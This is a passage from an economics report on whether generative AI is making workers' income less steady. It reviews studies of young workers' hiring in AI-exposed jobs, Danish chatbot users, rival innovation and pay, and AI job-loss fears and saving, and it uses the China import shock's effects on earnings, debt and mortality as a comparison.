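People may still choose this work because their alternatives are worse. In Kenya, *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work* (2026) found that online freelancers could earn more from foreign clients than from local work, though an uneven supply of tasks and unpaid time spent searching for them made their income less consistent. Many of the American data workers valued being able to work from home, and 34 percent reported a disability.

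AI may soon bring this kind of waiting to ordinary freelancing. Along with its third-quarter results, Upwork announced a service that connects clients, and AI agents acting for them, with freelancers who are online and ready to start immediately. The service could fill some of the empty hours between contracts, but it could also favor people who wait at their computers all day without pay in case a job comes in. That waiting would resemble the on-call shifts in shops that several cities have restricted.

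Like ride-hailing drivers, data workers can easily connect their income to AI. In the American survey, 52 percent thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent thought they were training it to replace their own.

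## Salaried workers in AI-exposed jobs: pay, job loss and saving

Before ChatGPT, the typical salaried worker in the United States got exactly the same pay from one month to the next. Salaried office work is also the most exposed to AI, so if AI were making pay less steady for people who stay in their jobs, the change should be easy to spot there. The evidence so far mostly points instead to companies hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, while people who already have those jobs have mostly kept them at about the same pay.

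### Fewer young workers, similar pay

The most detailed American numbers come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups ranked by AI exposure and tracked employment by age.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. The study's headline figure is that employment in the exposed groups was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. Only about half of that gap comes from a fall in exposed jobs, and the rest comes from growth in the others. The same calculation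 gave 15 percent with data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened since then.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while the rate at which workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Reduced hiring affects income volatility differently from layoffs because people who aren't hired don't lose a paycheck.

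Slow hiring also makes losing a job more expensive. Suppose the chance of losing a job in a given year falls from 10 to 8 percent, but finding another takes six months instead of four. The average worker's expected loss still rises, from 0.40 to 0.48 months of pay.

Palmer (2026) reported in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that AI has made the job market as tough as in a major recession for some recent graduates, especially in computer science. People who start their careers in a recession tend to earn less for years afterwards. If the same happens to these graduates, they will earn less than they otherwise would have for years, even if their pay never drops.

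Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious link to exposure. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and stock, which are largest in the most exposed jobs. If a consultant with a $90,000 salary and a $15,000 bonus loses the bonus, total pay falls by 14 percent but base pay doesn't change. The figures are also annual, so they can't show monthly swings.

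### How much of the gap is due to AI?

The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The biggest problem is that differences in education may explain much of it. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points and was only borderline significant. In a second sample, it shrank from 19 to 6 points and was no longer significant.

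Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in school, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, the adjustment is right and AI accounts for at most 9 points. The two explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates.

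Exposed jobs also did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. They gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their 2018–2019 level, and most of that further drop came after ChatGPT's release.

Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in national data from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The result is therefore fairly reliable for the offices where most exposed salaried workers are, but it probably shouldn't be extended to the whole economy.

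The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they use it as an aid. Employment of young workers fell where people handed tasks over but not where they used Claude as an aid. High interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, though the finding depends on one company's classification of its own users.

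### Counting jobs that don't exist

Another way to look for AI's effect is to compare white-collar employment with its past trend. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, did this in November 2026. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have had 33.4 million if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to workers "not being hired in the first place," which matches the ADP evidence.

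The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the choice of trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the faster growth of 2015 to 2019, 1.9 percent a year, and gets a shortfall of roughly 3 million. The two counts also seem to cover different jobs, since Levanon's shortfall is about 8 percent of the trend level, which implies a trend of more than 37 million jobs.

Neither count is enough to establish the cause. The November report mentions higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible explanations, and April 2023 came soon after that hiring boom. The report's finding on job advertisements is more telling. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

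### Danish workers who use chatbots

Exposure measures describe what AI could do in an occupation, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) also identified which workers in Denmark were using it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations including accountants, software developers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users.

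Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had not measurably changed average earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for daily users and for people whose employers had invested in chatbots and training.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the ADP data, but no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the hiring slump through December 2024, when the data end. However, firms that haven't adopted AI could be hiring less because they expect to adopt it soon, and comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss that. The American gap has also widened considerably since then.

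Earnings risk can rise even when the average effect is zero. If chatbots raised pay by 10 percent for half of their users and cut it by 10 percent for the other half, the average wouldn't change. The study reports average effects, which can't show whether individual workers' pay has started to vary more.

The study did find large income changes in one group, chatbot users who switched occupations. Chatbot users were more likely to have switched, often into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did. By most measures their income became more volatile, though the change was a gain that they presumably welcomed.

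### How a rival's invention reaches a paycheck

Workers can also lose income because of technology their employer never uses. If a competitor invents something better, their employer loses customers and cuts jobs. Green, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers*, measured this with American patents and the tax records of 780,000 workers from 1980 to 2020. The study covers technology in general, so it can suggest what AI might do but doesn't measure AI's effects so far.

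The researchers estimated the value of each patent granted to a listed company from how its stock price reacted to the grant. If a company worth $10 billion gains half a percent because of the grant, investors have in effect valued the patent at about $50 million. The researchers added up the value of each firm's patents for the year and divided by the firm's assets, so that large firms didn't look more inventive just because they file more patents. They also calculated the same ratio for all of each firm's competitors in its industry.

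They then compared each worker's average earnings over the following five years with the average over the three years before. Averaging smooths out brief gaps and one-off payments, so the study is designed to detect lasting changes. It also follows workers who move to another employer, which is essential because many of the losses come from changing jobs.

The main results come from dividing the change in workers' earnings by the change in their firm's profits:

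pass-through = percent change in earnings ÷ percent change in profits

When a firm's own innovation rose by one standard deviation, its profits rose by 5.6 percent and its workers' earnings by 0.8 percent, a pass-through of 0.14. When its rivals' innovation rose by one standard deviation, its profits fell by 4.1 percent and its workers' earnings by 1.2 percent, a pass-through of 0.29. Workers therefore shared in losses about twice as much as in gains. Ten years later, earnings were still down 1.2 percent after rivals' innovation, while the gain from the employer's own innovation had faded to 0.6 percent.

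Green and colleagues explain the difference by who shares the gains and losses. A firm that is doing well hires more people, and some of the extra pay goes to them, but when a firm loses customers, the cuts fall only on its existing staff. Consistent with this, a rival's innovation hardly changed average pay at the firm but reduced employment by 2.7 percent. Any study of AI that measures pay only among people who still have their jobs would miss such job losses.

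### A few large losses

Losses vary widely between workers around the 1.2 percent average. If 100 people who each earn $100,000 lose 1.2 percent of their combined pay, the total loss is $120,000 a year. Each person could lose $1,200, or one could lose $50,000, half their pay, while the other 99 lose about $700 each.

Green and colleagues found something closer to the second case. When a rival innovated, the median change in workers' earnings was 0.8 points lower, and the 5th percentile of earnings changes was 2.2 points lower. Losses were larger still for the top 5 percent of earners in each industry.

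| Effect on five-year earnings growth, in percentage points | All workers | Top 5 percent of earners |
|---|---|---|
| Own firm innovates, average | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| Rivals innovate, average | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| Rivals innovate, middle worker | −0.8 | −2 |
| Rivals innovate, 5th percentile | −2.2 | −7.1 |

Job loss accounts for much of this. A rival's innovation raised the chance of an involuntary job loss within five years by 0.81 percentage points overall and by 1.87 points for high earners. The tax records don't give reasons for leaving, so the researchers counted a job loss as involuntary if the worker changed employer and had earnings growth in the bottom fifth. That count includes some people who chose a lower-paid job.

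High earners probably lose more because their pay reflects skills that are worth most at their current firm. An engineer who has spent ten years on one company's turbine design may have nowhere else to use that knowledge. The researchers found support for this when they compared patents that broke new ground with patents that resembled a firm's earlier ones. Groundbreaking patents raised profits by 9.3 percent and other patents by 3.9 percent, but top earners' pay rose less after the groundbreaking ones (2.3 points, against 2.8).

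A small chance of a large loss harms workers by more than the expected loss. A 1 percent chance of losing half of one's pay is an expected loss of 0.5 percent, but a worker with no savings and a risk aversion of 2, the usual value in the studies of hourly pay, would give up about 1 percent of their pay to avoid it. A 1 percent chance of a 50 percent raise would be worth only a third of a percent to the same worker. Green and colleagues estimate from a model that high earners would give up several percent of their yearly spending to avoid a policy that encouraged firms to take business from each other. Many lower-paid workers would benefit from the policy because they would have more chances to find a better job.

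It's uncertain how well this carries over to AI. In the study's simplest model, pay depends on how productive a firm is compared with its rivals, so if every accounting firm buys the same chatbot, none gains on the others and no customers move. The Danish results fit that so far, since workers at firms that adopted chatbots didn't pull ahead of the rest. The study also doesn't cover the harm people usually worry about, that their own employer will use AI to do their work. The closest parallel to what it does cover would be a new company that uses AI to do legal or design work for much less and takes an established firm's clients.

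### Lasting risk among skilled workers

Braxton and colleagues also found evidence, beyond the patent data, that skilled workers face more lasting risk. They published their final results in December 2025, following the conference draft cited earlier on hourly pay. They used a Kalman filter, a statistical method that updates its estimate of a person's lasting earnings level with each new year's pay. If someone's pay drops from $80,000 to $70,000 and recovers a year later, the method ends up treating most of the drop as temporary. If pay stays at $70,000, the method gradually lowers its estimate.

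They found that the risk of lasting changes in earnings has risen by 12.5 percent since the 1980s, among both employed and unemployed workers, while the risk of temporary changes has fallen. The rise was again mostly among high-skill workers, and they linked it to the adoption of new technology. The lasting damage from unemployment doubled, compared with a 50 percent increase in the draft. This doubling seems more important for someone in an exposed job than the modest 12.5 percent rise in risk.

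Lasting changes can also be increases, but in a study of the earnings of millions of American men, Guvenen, Karahan and colleagues (2021) found that high earners' raises faded quickly while their losses persisted. Low earners had the reverse pattern. So an analyst earning $150,000 who loses a job is less likely to get back to that salary than a low earner is to recover from a bad year.

None of these studies covers generative AI, but they agree on the kind of loss to expect. New technology has mostly raised skilled workers' risk of one large and lasting loss, and there is no sign that it makes salaries vary more from month to month.

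### What monthly data could show

The median monthly change would hardly register this kind of loss because it misses rare drops in pay. An analyst who loses a job paying $8,000 a month, spends six months without work and then takes one paying $6,000 would still have a median monthly change of zero over two years.

Researchers could settle the question with existing records. Denmark has data on monthly earnings for every job since 2008. In the United States, Ganong and colleagues' payroll analysis measures monthly swings in pay, and researchers could extend it past 2023 and split the results by AI exposure. For each occupation, they would need to measure the typical monthly change in pay and the share of workers, including those who lose their jobs, whose pay falls by, say, 25 percent and stays down for a year.

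If AI is making salaries unsteady, measured salary instability should rise faster in exposed occupations after 2022. If AI is causing rare but lasting losses, salary instability should stay near zero while measured lasting losses rise. The data would have to include bonuses, since employers can cut them without changing salaries. On current evidence, rare but lasting losses look more likely than unsteady salaries, though neither may appear if AI continues to affect mainly people without jobs.

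### One chance in five

Workers in exposed jobs are more worried than the layoff figures would justify. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 25,000 American workers, conducted in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. It asked workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent, with 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among others. The survey put this question to all respondents only in the last round, so the 20 percent figure can't show whether fear has been rising.

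That average is a poor guide to what the typical worker thinks. Among those who didn't use AI at work, 53 percent put the risk below 5 percent, so a worried minority must be pulling the average up. Among those who did, 40 percent put it below 5 percent, while 10 percent thought they were more likely than not to lose their jobs.

The 20 percent figure is also high compared with workers' estimates of their overall risk of job loss. In a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 percent, and the actual rate was about 16 percent. A 13 percent yearly risk comes to about 24 percent over two years. If AI alone accounted for 20 points of that, only about 4 points would remain for all other causes. Some respondents were probably expressing a feeling rather than estimating a probability.

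Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on job advertisements or job losses in more exposed occupations. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out mass displacement, but leaned towards slightly fewer advertisements and slightly more job losses. Hartley and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California as agreeing with their results, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same study for suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

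Workers seem to form these fears by using AI. Within the same broad occupation, ten more hours a week of AI use went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk. The most worried users were more likely to use it for programming and mathematics, and the least worried for writing. An engineer who watches a model write working code sees it do the main part of the job, unlike a manager who uses it to tidy up emails. But people who are already worried may also use AI more to keep up, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

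Workers' fears could prove accurate over the next two years even if they did not match the past two. They can also affect household budgets whether or not they are accurate, because people who expect to lose income change what they spend and save.

### Saving for a loss that may never come

Standard theory predicts that worried workers will save more. Suppose someone earns $100,000 this year and has an 80 percent chance of earning the same next year and a 20 percent chance of earning $50,000. Next year's expected income is $90,000. If that income were certain, someone who wanted to spend the same amount in both years would save $5,000 now and spend $95,000 each year.

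Because it isn't certain, the person should save more. With risk aversion of 2, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ spending². The best amount to save, s, makes an extra dollar worth as much this year as it is on average next year (in thousands of dollars, ignoring interest):

1 ÷ (100 − s)² = 0.8 ÷ (100 + s)² + 0.2 ÷ (50 + s)²

People would save about $9,700. Of this, $5,000 is for the lower expected income, and the other $4,700 is precautionary saving, which people set aside only because the future is uncertain.

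Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, according to Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*. That difference is large compared with the share of all workers who expected to save less, which was 11 percent in 2024 and 21 percent in 2025. The estimate uses questions that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added to a national survey in December of both years, and it adjusts for income, demographics and whether people had already been saving less the year before.

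One explanation is that the worried workers couldn't afford to save more. About 41 percent of workers in 2025 said they could no longer afford everything they had bought in 2024, and 35 percent of this group expected to save less, against 11 percent of the others. People who reported money trouble but no fear of AI were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less than people with neither problem, and the gap was nearly twice as large for people with both.

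The question was about saving over the next year, which may also matter. Someone who expects to lose their job during that year would expect to be living off savings by the end of it. That is consistent with the theory, which is about saving before the loss. Chapleau and colleagues make the related point that the theory's prediction assumes people don't expect to lose their jobs soon.

The evidence is also thin. The survey reaches about 1,300 household heads at a time, some of whom don't have jobs, and only about 10 percent of respondents in 2025 feared losing their own job to AI. The worried group in each round therefore probably contained not much more than 100 people, and splitting it by age or sex leaves very few in each subgroup. Worried workers over 45 seemed the most likely to expect to save less, by 21 points compared with younger workers who weren't worried, but that difference could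 easily be due to chance. The survey also recorded plans, which nobody has checked against bank balances.

Fear of AI may matter less than the general rise in pessimism. Unworried workers were about 10 points more likely to expect to save less in 2025 than in 2024. Workers worried about AI were about 15 points more likely to expect this in both years than unworried workers were in 2024, so the gap between the two groups in 2025 was only about 5 points.

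If people act on these plans, those most worried about losing their income will have the least to fall back on when they lose it. Earlier research that Hartley and colleagues cite found that workers change their spending when they think a layoff is likely. Testing whether AI fears have this effect would require linking the survey answers to the same people's accounts.

### Mortgages and steady pay

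Salaried workers can borrow more than people with the same average income but less regular pay, because lenders treat a steady salary as the safest kind of income. Last year's pay stubs are a reasonable guide to monthly swings in income, but they show little about the risk of one large, lasting loss.

A household with a single salary of $100,000, or $8,333 a month before tax, would pay $2,528 a month on a $400,000, 30-year mortgage at 6.5 percent. That is 30 percent of its income. The average loss in the patent study, 1.2 percent, would raise the share to 31 percent, a barely noticeable change. A lasting 30 percent pay cut would raise it to 43 percent, and losing half of the salary would raise it to 61 percent. Missed payments would come almost entirely from the few households with large losses, so a lender who planned for the average loss would greatly underestimate how many payments would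 be missed.

The mortgage payment doesn't fall with the borrower's income. During six months without work, the household in this example would need about $15,200 for the mortgage alone. It would also struggle to refinance on better terms without a salary to show a new lender. Selling the house is the usual way out, but that works less well if many exposed workers in the same city need to sell at the same time.

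Households can't easily insure themselves against this with investments. Someone who owns shares in a whole industry doesn't lose much when one firm takes customers from another, but a worker has only one job. An employee could buy shares in the rivals most likely to take the employer's business, but a $50,000 holding would have to grow to $350,000 to make up for losing $30,000 a year for ten years.

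So far, the clearest losses are in the hiring of workers aged 22 to 25, few of whom own homes. They are more likely to rent for longer, live with their parents or fall behind on student loans than to miss mortgage payments. Patent records suggest that high earners with large mortgages are the most exposed to AI, but neither the ADP data nor the Danish data show them losing jobs or pay to it. If that changes, missed mortgage payments will probably be a late sign, since many of these households could keep paying from savings for months.

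## Workers hit by Chinese imports: earnings, debt and health

Generative AI is too new for researchers to have followed the people it displaces for a decade or more. They have tracked American factory workers whose industries faced competition from China for that long, and the results are some of the best evidence on how rare but lasting losses affect earnings, debt and health.

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 2 percent in 1990 to 16 percent in 2011, rising faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American manufacturing employment fell from 18.3 million in 1991 to 13.9 million in 2007. Chinese imports caused only part of that fall. Estimates of the jobs lost to them range from 1 to 2 million, according to *AI versus the China Shock*, a June 2026 analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Fortune cites a higher estimate,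 that China accounted for 59 percent of American manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019.

### How economists measure exposure

The usual measure is the growth of Chinese imports in a worker's industry:

exposure = rise in imports from China ÷ American purchases of the industry's products at the start

If Americans bought $10 billion of lamps in 1991, and yearly lamp imports from China were $1.5 billion higher by 2007, a lamp worker's exposure to Chinese imports would be 15 percentage points. Exposure over that period averaged 7.7 points for all manufacturing workers, 16.7 for those in textiles, clothing and leather, and 0.6 for those in food and tobacco. Economists measure a place's exposure by averaging over the people who work there.

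Imports can also rise because Americans want more lamps, which helps American lamp makers too and hides some of the damage from Chinese competition. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (*Trade Adjustment*, 2014) therefore used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries as an instrumental variable, because sales of Chinese lamps in Germany or Japan should reflect China's growing capacity more than American tastes. Using this instrument roughly doubled the estimated loss of earnings.

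### Sixteen years of earnings

The 2014 study used Social Security records for about 508,000 people who had worked steadily from 1988 to 1991, a fifth of them in manufacturing. It assigned each person to their 1991 industry and added up their earnings from 1992 to 2007, wherever they later worked. In the main result, a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports earned less over those 16 years than a similar worker at the 25th percentile, and the gap was 46 percent of one year's starting pay. For someone who started on $48,000, that is about $22,000, or 2.9 percent of starting pay per year.

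Very little of the loss came from whole years without work, as time lost this way increased by only about two weeks over the period. But the records don't include hours, and they count anyone with a single day's pay as employed that year, so several months without a job would appear as low pay.

An older decline in industries such as clothing and furniture is unlikely to explain the losses of workers exposed to Chinese imports. The researchers looked at people who had worked from 1976 to 1991 in the industries that China would later hit. These earlier workers' losses were less than a tenth as large and not statistically significant.

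The average conceals large differences by pay. The figures below come from multiplying the study's estimates by the same gap in exposure.

| Change in earnings over 16 years, as a share of one year's starting pay | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Highest-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original employer | −59% | −57% | −61% |
| From other employers in the same sector | +6% | +18% | +15% |
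| From employers in other sectors or unrecorded industries | −69% | −28% | +45% |
| Total | −122% | −66% | −1% |

Workers in all three pay groups lost about the same amount at their original employer. The highest-paid third made up the loss at other employers, mostly outside manufacturing. The lowest-paid third ended up 1.2 years' pay behind because they recovered almost nothing at other factories and earned less outside manufacturing than similar workers did.

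Low-paid workers mostly moved to other factories, where they often faced Chinese competition again. Autor and colleagues suggest that these workers stayed in manufacturing because it paid them more than they could earn elsewhere, even after trade pushed factory wages down. Skills useful in only one industry could also have kept people from leaving. Workers with less than five years at their employer lost about a year's pay, compared with about 12 percent of a year's pay for those with longer service.

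Government benefits replaced little of the lost earnings. Disability insurance replaced about 5 percent, and the records don't cover unemployment benefits or aid for workers displaced by trade.

The method compares factory workers with one another, so it would miss any fall in pay that affected all low-skilled workers equally. The true losses could therefore be larger.

These results conflict with the patent study of salaried workers, in which the top 5 percent of earners lost the most when a rival innovated. The two studies define high earners differently, but the kind of shock probably explains more of the conflict. Chinese imports hurt whole factory industries, and a well-paid accountant or engineer could take general skills to a hospital or a bank. The losses in the patent study likely came from skills tied to a single firm, which are harder to use elsewhere.

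### Places recovered but their workers didn't

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked census answers to employment records and followed local labor markets with more and less exposure to Chinese imports to 2019. Manufacturing jobs had not come back to the more exposed places by then, but after 2010 growth in other industries more than replaced them.

Young adults and immigrants in their first American jobs accounted for nearly all of the job recovery in areas hit by Chinese imports. Few former factory workers moved into the growing industries. The new jobs were mostly in relatively low-paying sectors, such as restaurants, shops, schools and medical services. On average, the original workers did not leave the labor market altogether, but their earnings did not fully recover. They were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another area.

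A town can gain jobs while a smaller share of its adults work, if its adult population grows faster than its jobs. Suppose 6,000 of a town's 10,000 adults have jobs. The town loses 600 factory jobs and gains 700 in shops and clinics, but few people leave and newcomers arrive, so the adult population grows to 10,600. The town now has 6,100 jobs, but its employment rate has fallen from 60 to 57.5 percent.

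Most people didn't move to where the jobs were, although moving is the usual remedy in economic theory. Someone who judged the shock by the number of local jobs in 2019 would conclude that it was over.

### Did imports make pay riskier?

In *International Trade and Labor Income Risk in the United States*, a draft of an article published in 2014, Krishna and Senses (2009) measured how much uncertainty workers faced, which an average loss doesn't show. They used a government survey that recorded people's monthly earnings for about three years at a time, in 1993–1995, 1996–1998 and 2001–2003.

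They first removed the part of pay that age, education, occupation and similar characteristics could predict. They then measured how widely the remaining changes in pay varied between workers over different lengths of time:

variance of pay changes over n months = 2 × transitory variance + n × persistent variance

A transitory shock affects only the month in which it happens, so it adds the same amount to the variance of the change between two months however far apart they are. Persistent shocks accumulate. If the variance is 0.056 for changes over 12 months and 0.092 for changes over 24, the extra 12 months added 0.036, so the persistent variance is 0.003 a month. The remaining 0.020 of the 12-month variance comes from the transitory shocks in the first and last months, so the transitory variance is half of that, or 0.010.

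In their preferred estimates, Krishna and Senses also filtered out income shocks that lasted up to a year. The yearly standard deviation of persistent income shocks in manufacturing rose from 13 percent in the first survey to 19 percent in the last.

They then compared 18 industries over time. When imports' share of an industry's market rose by 10 percent of its 1993 level (for example, from 15 to 16.5 percent of the market), the standard deviation of persistent shocks rose by about 23 percent. The effect was similar (27 percent) among workers who stayed in the same industry throughout, so the riskier pay didn't come only from people being forced into new fields.

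The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in imports, and it depends heavily on the filter. When the researchers removed only shocks that lasted a single month, the increase was 5 percent. They have good reason to prefer the longer filter, since a loss that lasts six months isn't permanent. But each survey ran for only about three years, so they couldn't distinguish a three-year setback from a lifelong one. They also left out the 13 percent of respondents whose pay in some month was extremely far from their average, which probably removed some of the worst losses.

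The study counts imports from all countries and does not use an instrumental variable. Krishna and Senses argue that the most likely bias would hide the effect, because a government might protect industries where pay was becoming riskier. Controlling for technology, offshoring and union membership made little difference to the result.

In a follow-up study, *Trade, Human Capital, and Income Risk*, Deng, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found that import competition raised income risk most for people with long experience in their industry. This doesn't contradict the finding that workers with fewer years at their firm lost more on average, since income risk is different from average losses and years in an industry are different from years at a firm.

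Krishna and Senses focused on the persistent part of pay changes because errors in survey answers look just like temporary changes in pay. Their study gives good reason to think that import competition increased the size of lasting pay changes, but it can't show whether paychecks also became less steady from month to month.

### Why a lasting loss costs so much more

Suppose two workers each earn $48,000 a year and have 20 years left until retirement. One loses 10 percent of their pay, $4,800, for a single year. The other loses the same amount every year until retirement. Ignoring interest, the first can spread the loss over 20 years by spending $240 less a year, a cut of half a percent, while the second has to spend $4,800 less every year.

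The gap between permanent and one-year changes is even wider for risk. Suppose each change is equally likely to be a 10 percent gain or a 10 percent loss. With risk aversion of 2, the formula used earlier for hourly pay puts the cost of the permanent risk at 1 percent of income, or $480 a year. A one-year change moves spending by only half a percent, so its risk costs about $1.20 a year. The permanent change moves spending 20 times as much, and its risk costs 400 times as much because the formula squares the size of the swings in spending.

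Someone with no savings or access to credit can't spread the loss, so their spending would move by the full 10 percent in the bad or good year. That costs $480 once, or $24 a year over the 20 years. This is much more than the $1.20 a year for someone who can spread the loss, but still a twentieth of the cost of the permanent change.

Krishna and Senses used a fuller version of this calculation. Their 2009 draft estimated that the added risk from a 10 percent rise in imports' market share was as harmful as losing 4 to 11 percent of lifetime spending. Krishna and Senses (2014) kept the 23 percent estimate but lowered the equivalent loss to 2 to 6 percent. Neither range includes the benefits of trade, such as lower prices, and they warn against reading their work as a case for trade protection.

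### Borrowing against the house

Households that don't know how long a loss will last can treat a lasting one as temporary. In *Import Competition and Household Debt*, Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues (2022) used individual credit records to compare regions with more and less exposure to foreign competition after China joined the WTO. Debt rose significantly more in the more exposed regions. Homeowners there borrowed mostly by refinancing their homes to take out cash, and the effect was concentrated where house prices were growing strongly.

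To separate import competition from local demand for loans, Equitable Growth's *How the opening to China may have partially fueled the U.S. housing bubble* uses shipping costs, since goods that are cheap to ship face more foreign rivals. A one standard deviation increase in exposure explained about 30 percent of the differences between regions in household debt growth, about as much as an equivalent increase in house prices. These comparisons between regions don't show how much of the national rise in debt came from trade.

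Households often borrow to keep up their spending through a bad year, so more debt isn't necessarily a sign of harm. But in an earlier draft, Barrot and colleagues (2018) found from survey data on expectations that households in affected areas underestimated how long their losses would last.

Suppose a family's income falls by $4,800 a year, and it raises its mortgage by $30,000 to cover the gap. At 6.5 percent over 30 years, the extra borrowing costs $2,275 a year. With a total shortfall of $7,075 a year, the family uses up the $30,000 in a little over four years but has to make the larger mortgage payments for another 26. If income had recovered after two years, the loan would have been reasonable.

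The same researchers argued in *Did Import Competition Boost Household Debt Demand?* (2018) that this borrowing left many households more vulnerable when house prices fell. The main limit on applying these findings elsewhere is that they come from a period of rising house prices, when lenders were unusually willing to refinance. In a flat housing market, or among renters, a similar loss of earnings would be more likely to lead to missed bills or credit card debt.

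### Overdoses and suicides

Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, studied how a change in American trade policy affected death rates. Before October 2000, Congress could have let tariffs on Chinese goods rise sharply. It then made the low rates permanent, which removed a threat that had discouraged trade. The change mattered most in counties whose industries the higher tariffs would have protected most. Pierce and Schott used difference-in-differences to compare death rates in those counties with rates elsewhere, before and after the change.

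Fatal drug overdoses rose more in the exposed counties, specifically among white people. Earlier trends in death rates didn't explain the difference, and it remained after controls for state laws on opioids and health care. Employment worsened and disability claims rose in the same places, which supports the idea that lost work caused the additional deaths.

The evidence on suicide is less settled. In an earlier draft, moving from a county at the 25th percentile of exposure to one at the 75th was associated with a 4.0 percent rise in the suicide rate, concentrated among white men. In a county with 10 suicides a year per 100,000 people, that is 0.4 more deaths per 100,000. The draft's suicide estimate was less sensitive to the choice of controls than its estimate for accidental poisoning, but the published abstract reports only overdoses. This change in emphasis is a reason for some caution,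 although both versions link the policy to more deaths.

County data also can't show whether the people who died had lost jobs themselves. They may have been relatives or neighbors of people who had, or may have lived where opioids were easier to get for reasons other than state law. A relative increase isn't enough to calculate how many of the country's overdose deaths trade caused.

### Is AI likely to repeat the China shock?

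The Economic Innovation Group argues that comparing AI with Chinese imports should make people worry less about AI. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* draws the opposite lesson and urges the United States to prepare for job losses before they arrive. Which view is right depends on how quickly AI spreads, whom it affects, where the gains go and whether employers cut jobs or hours.

The China shock took most of two decades, and about three-quarters of the growth in import competition from 1991 to 2007 came after 1999. AI could move faster. The Economic Innovation Group acknowledges that replacing someone who works on a laptop could be as simple as installing an AI agent, but it thinks a sudden shock is unlikely because data centers take years to build. Even a five-year rollout would be much faster than China's rise, and people with the same skills would be looking for work at the same time.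 Krishna and Senses suggest that such crowding may explain why pay was riskier for people who left the industries with the fastest import growth.

The think tank compared the 5 percent of workers most exposed to Chinese imports with several groups exposed to AI. Most of the workers exposed to imports had no education beyond high school. The broadest AI group consisted of workers for whom software could speed up at least half of their tasks. Most of them had a bachelor's degree, and 43 percent were in the top third of earners. The think tank expects office workers to cope well with AI because the best-paid third of factory workers lost almost nothing to Chinese imports.

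The comparison between Chinese imports and AI is weakest on how workers recover. Well-paid factory workers recovered by leaving manufacturing for industries that Chinese imports didn't threaten, but an accountant who loses a job to AI may find that banks, hospitals and universities are all using the same software.

The think tank's numbers are also less reassuring than they look. Its broadest group of workers exposed to AI makes up 27 percent of the workforce, and 57 percent of that group is outside the top third of earners. These lower- and middle-paid workers are about 15 percent of the workforce, compared with roughly 3 percent for the lower- and middle-paid workers most exposed to Chinese imports. Far fewer may lose their jobs.

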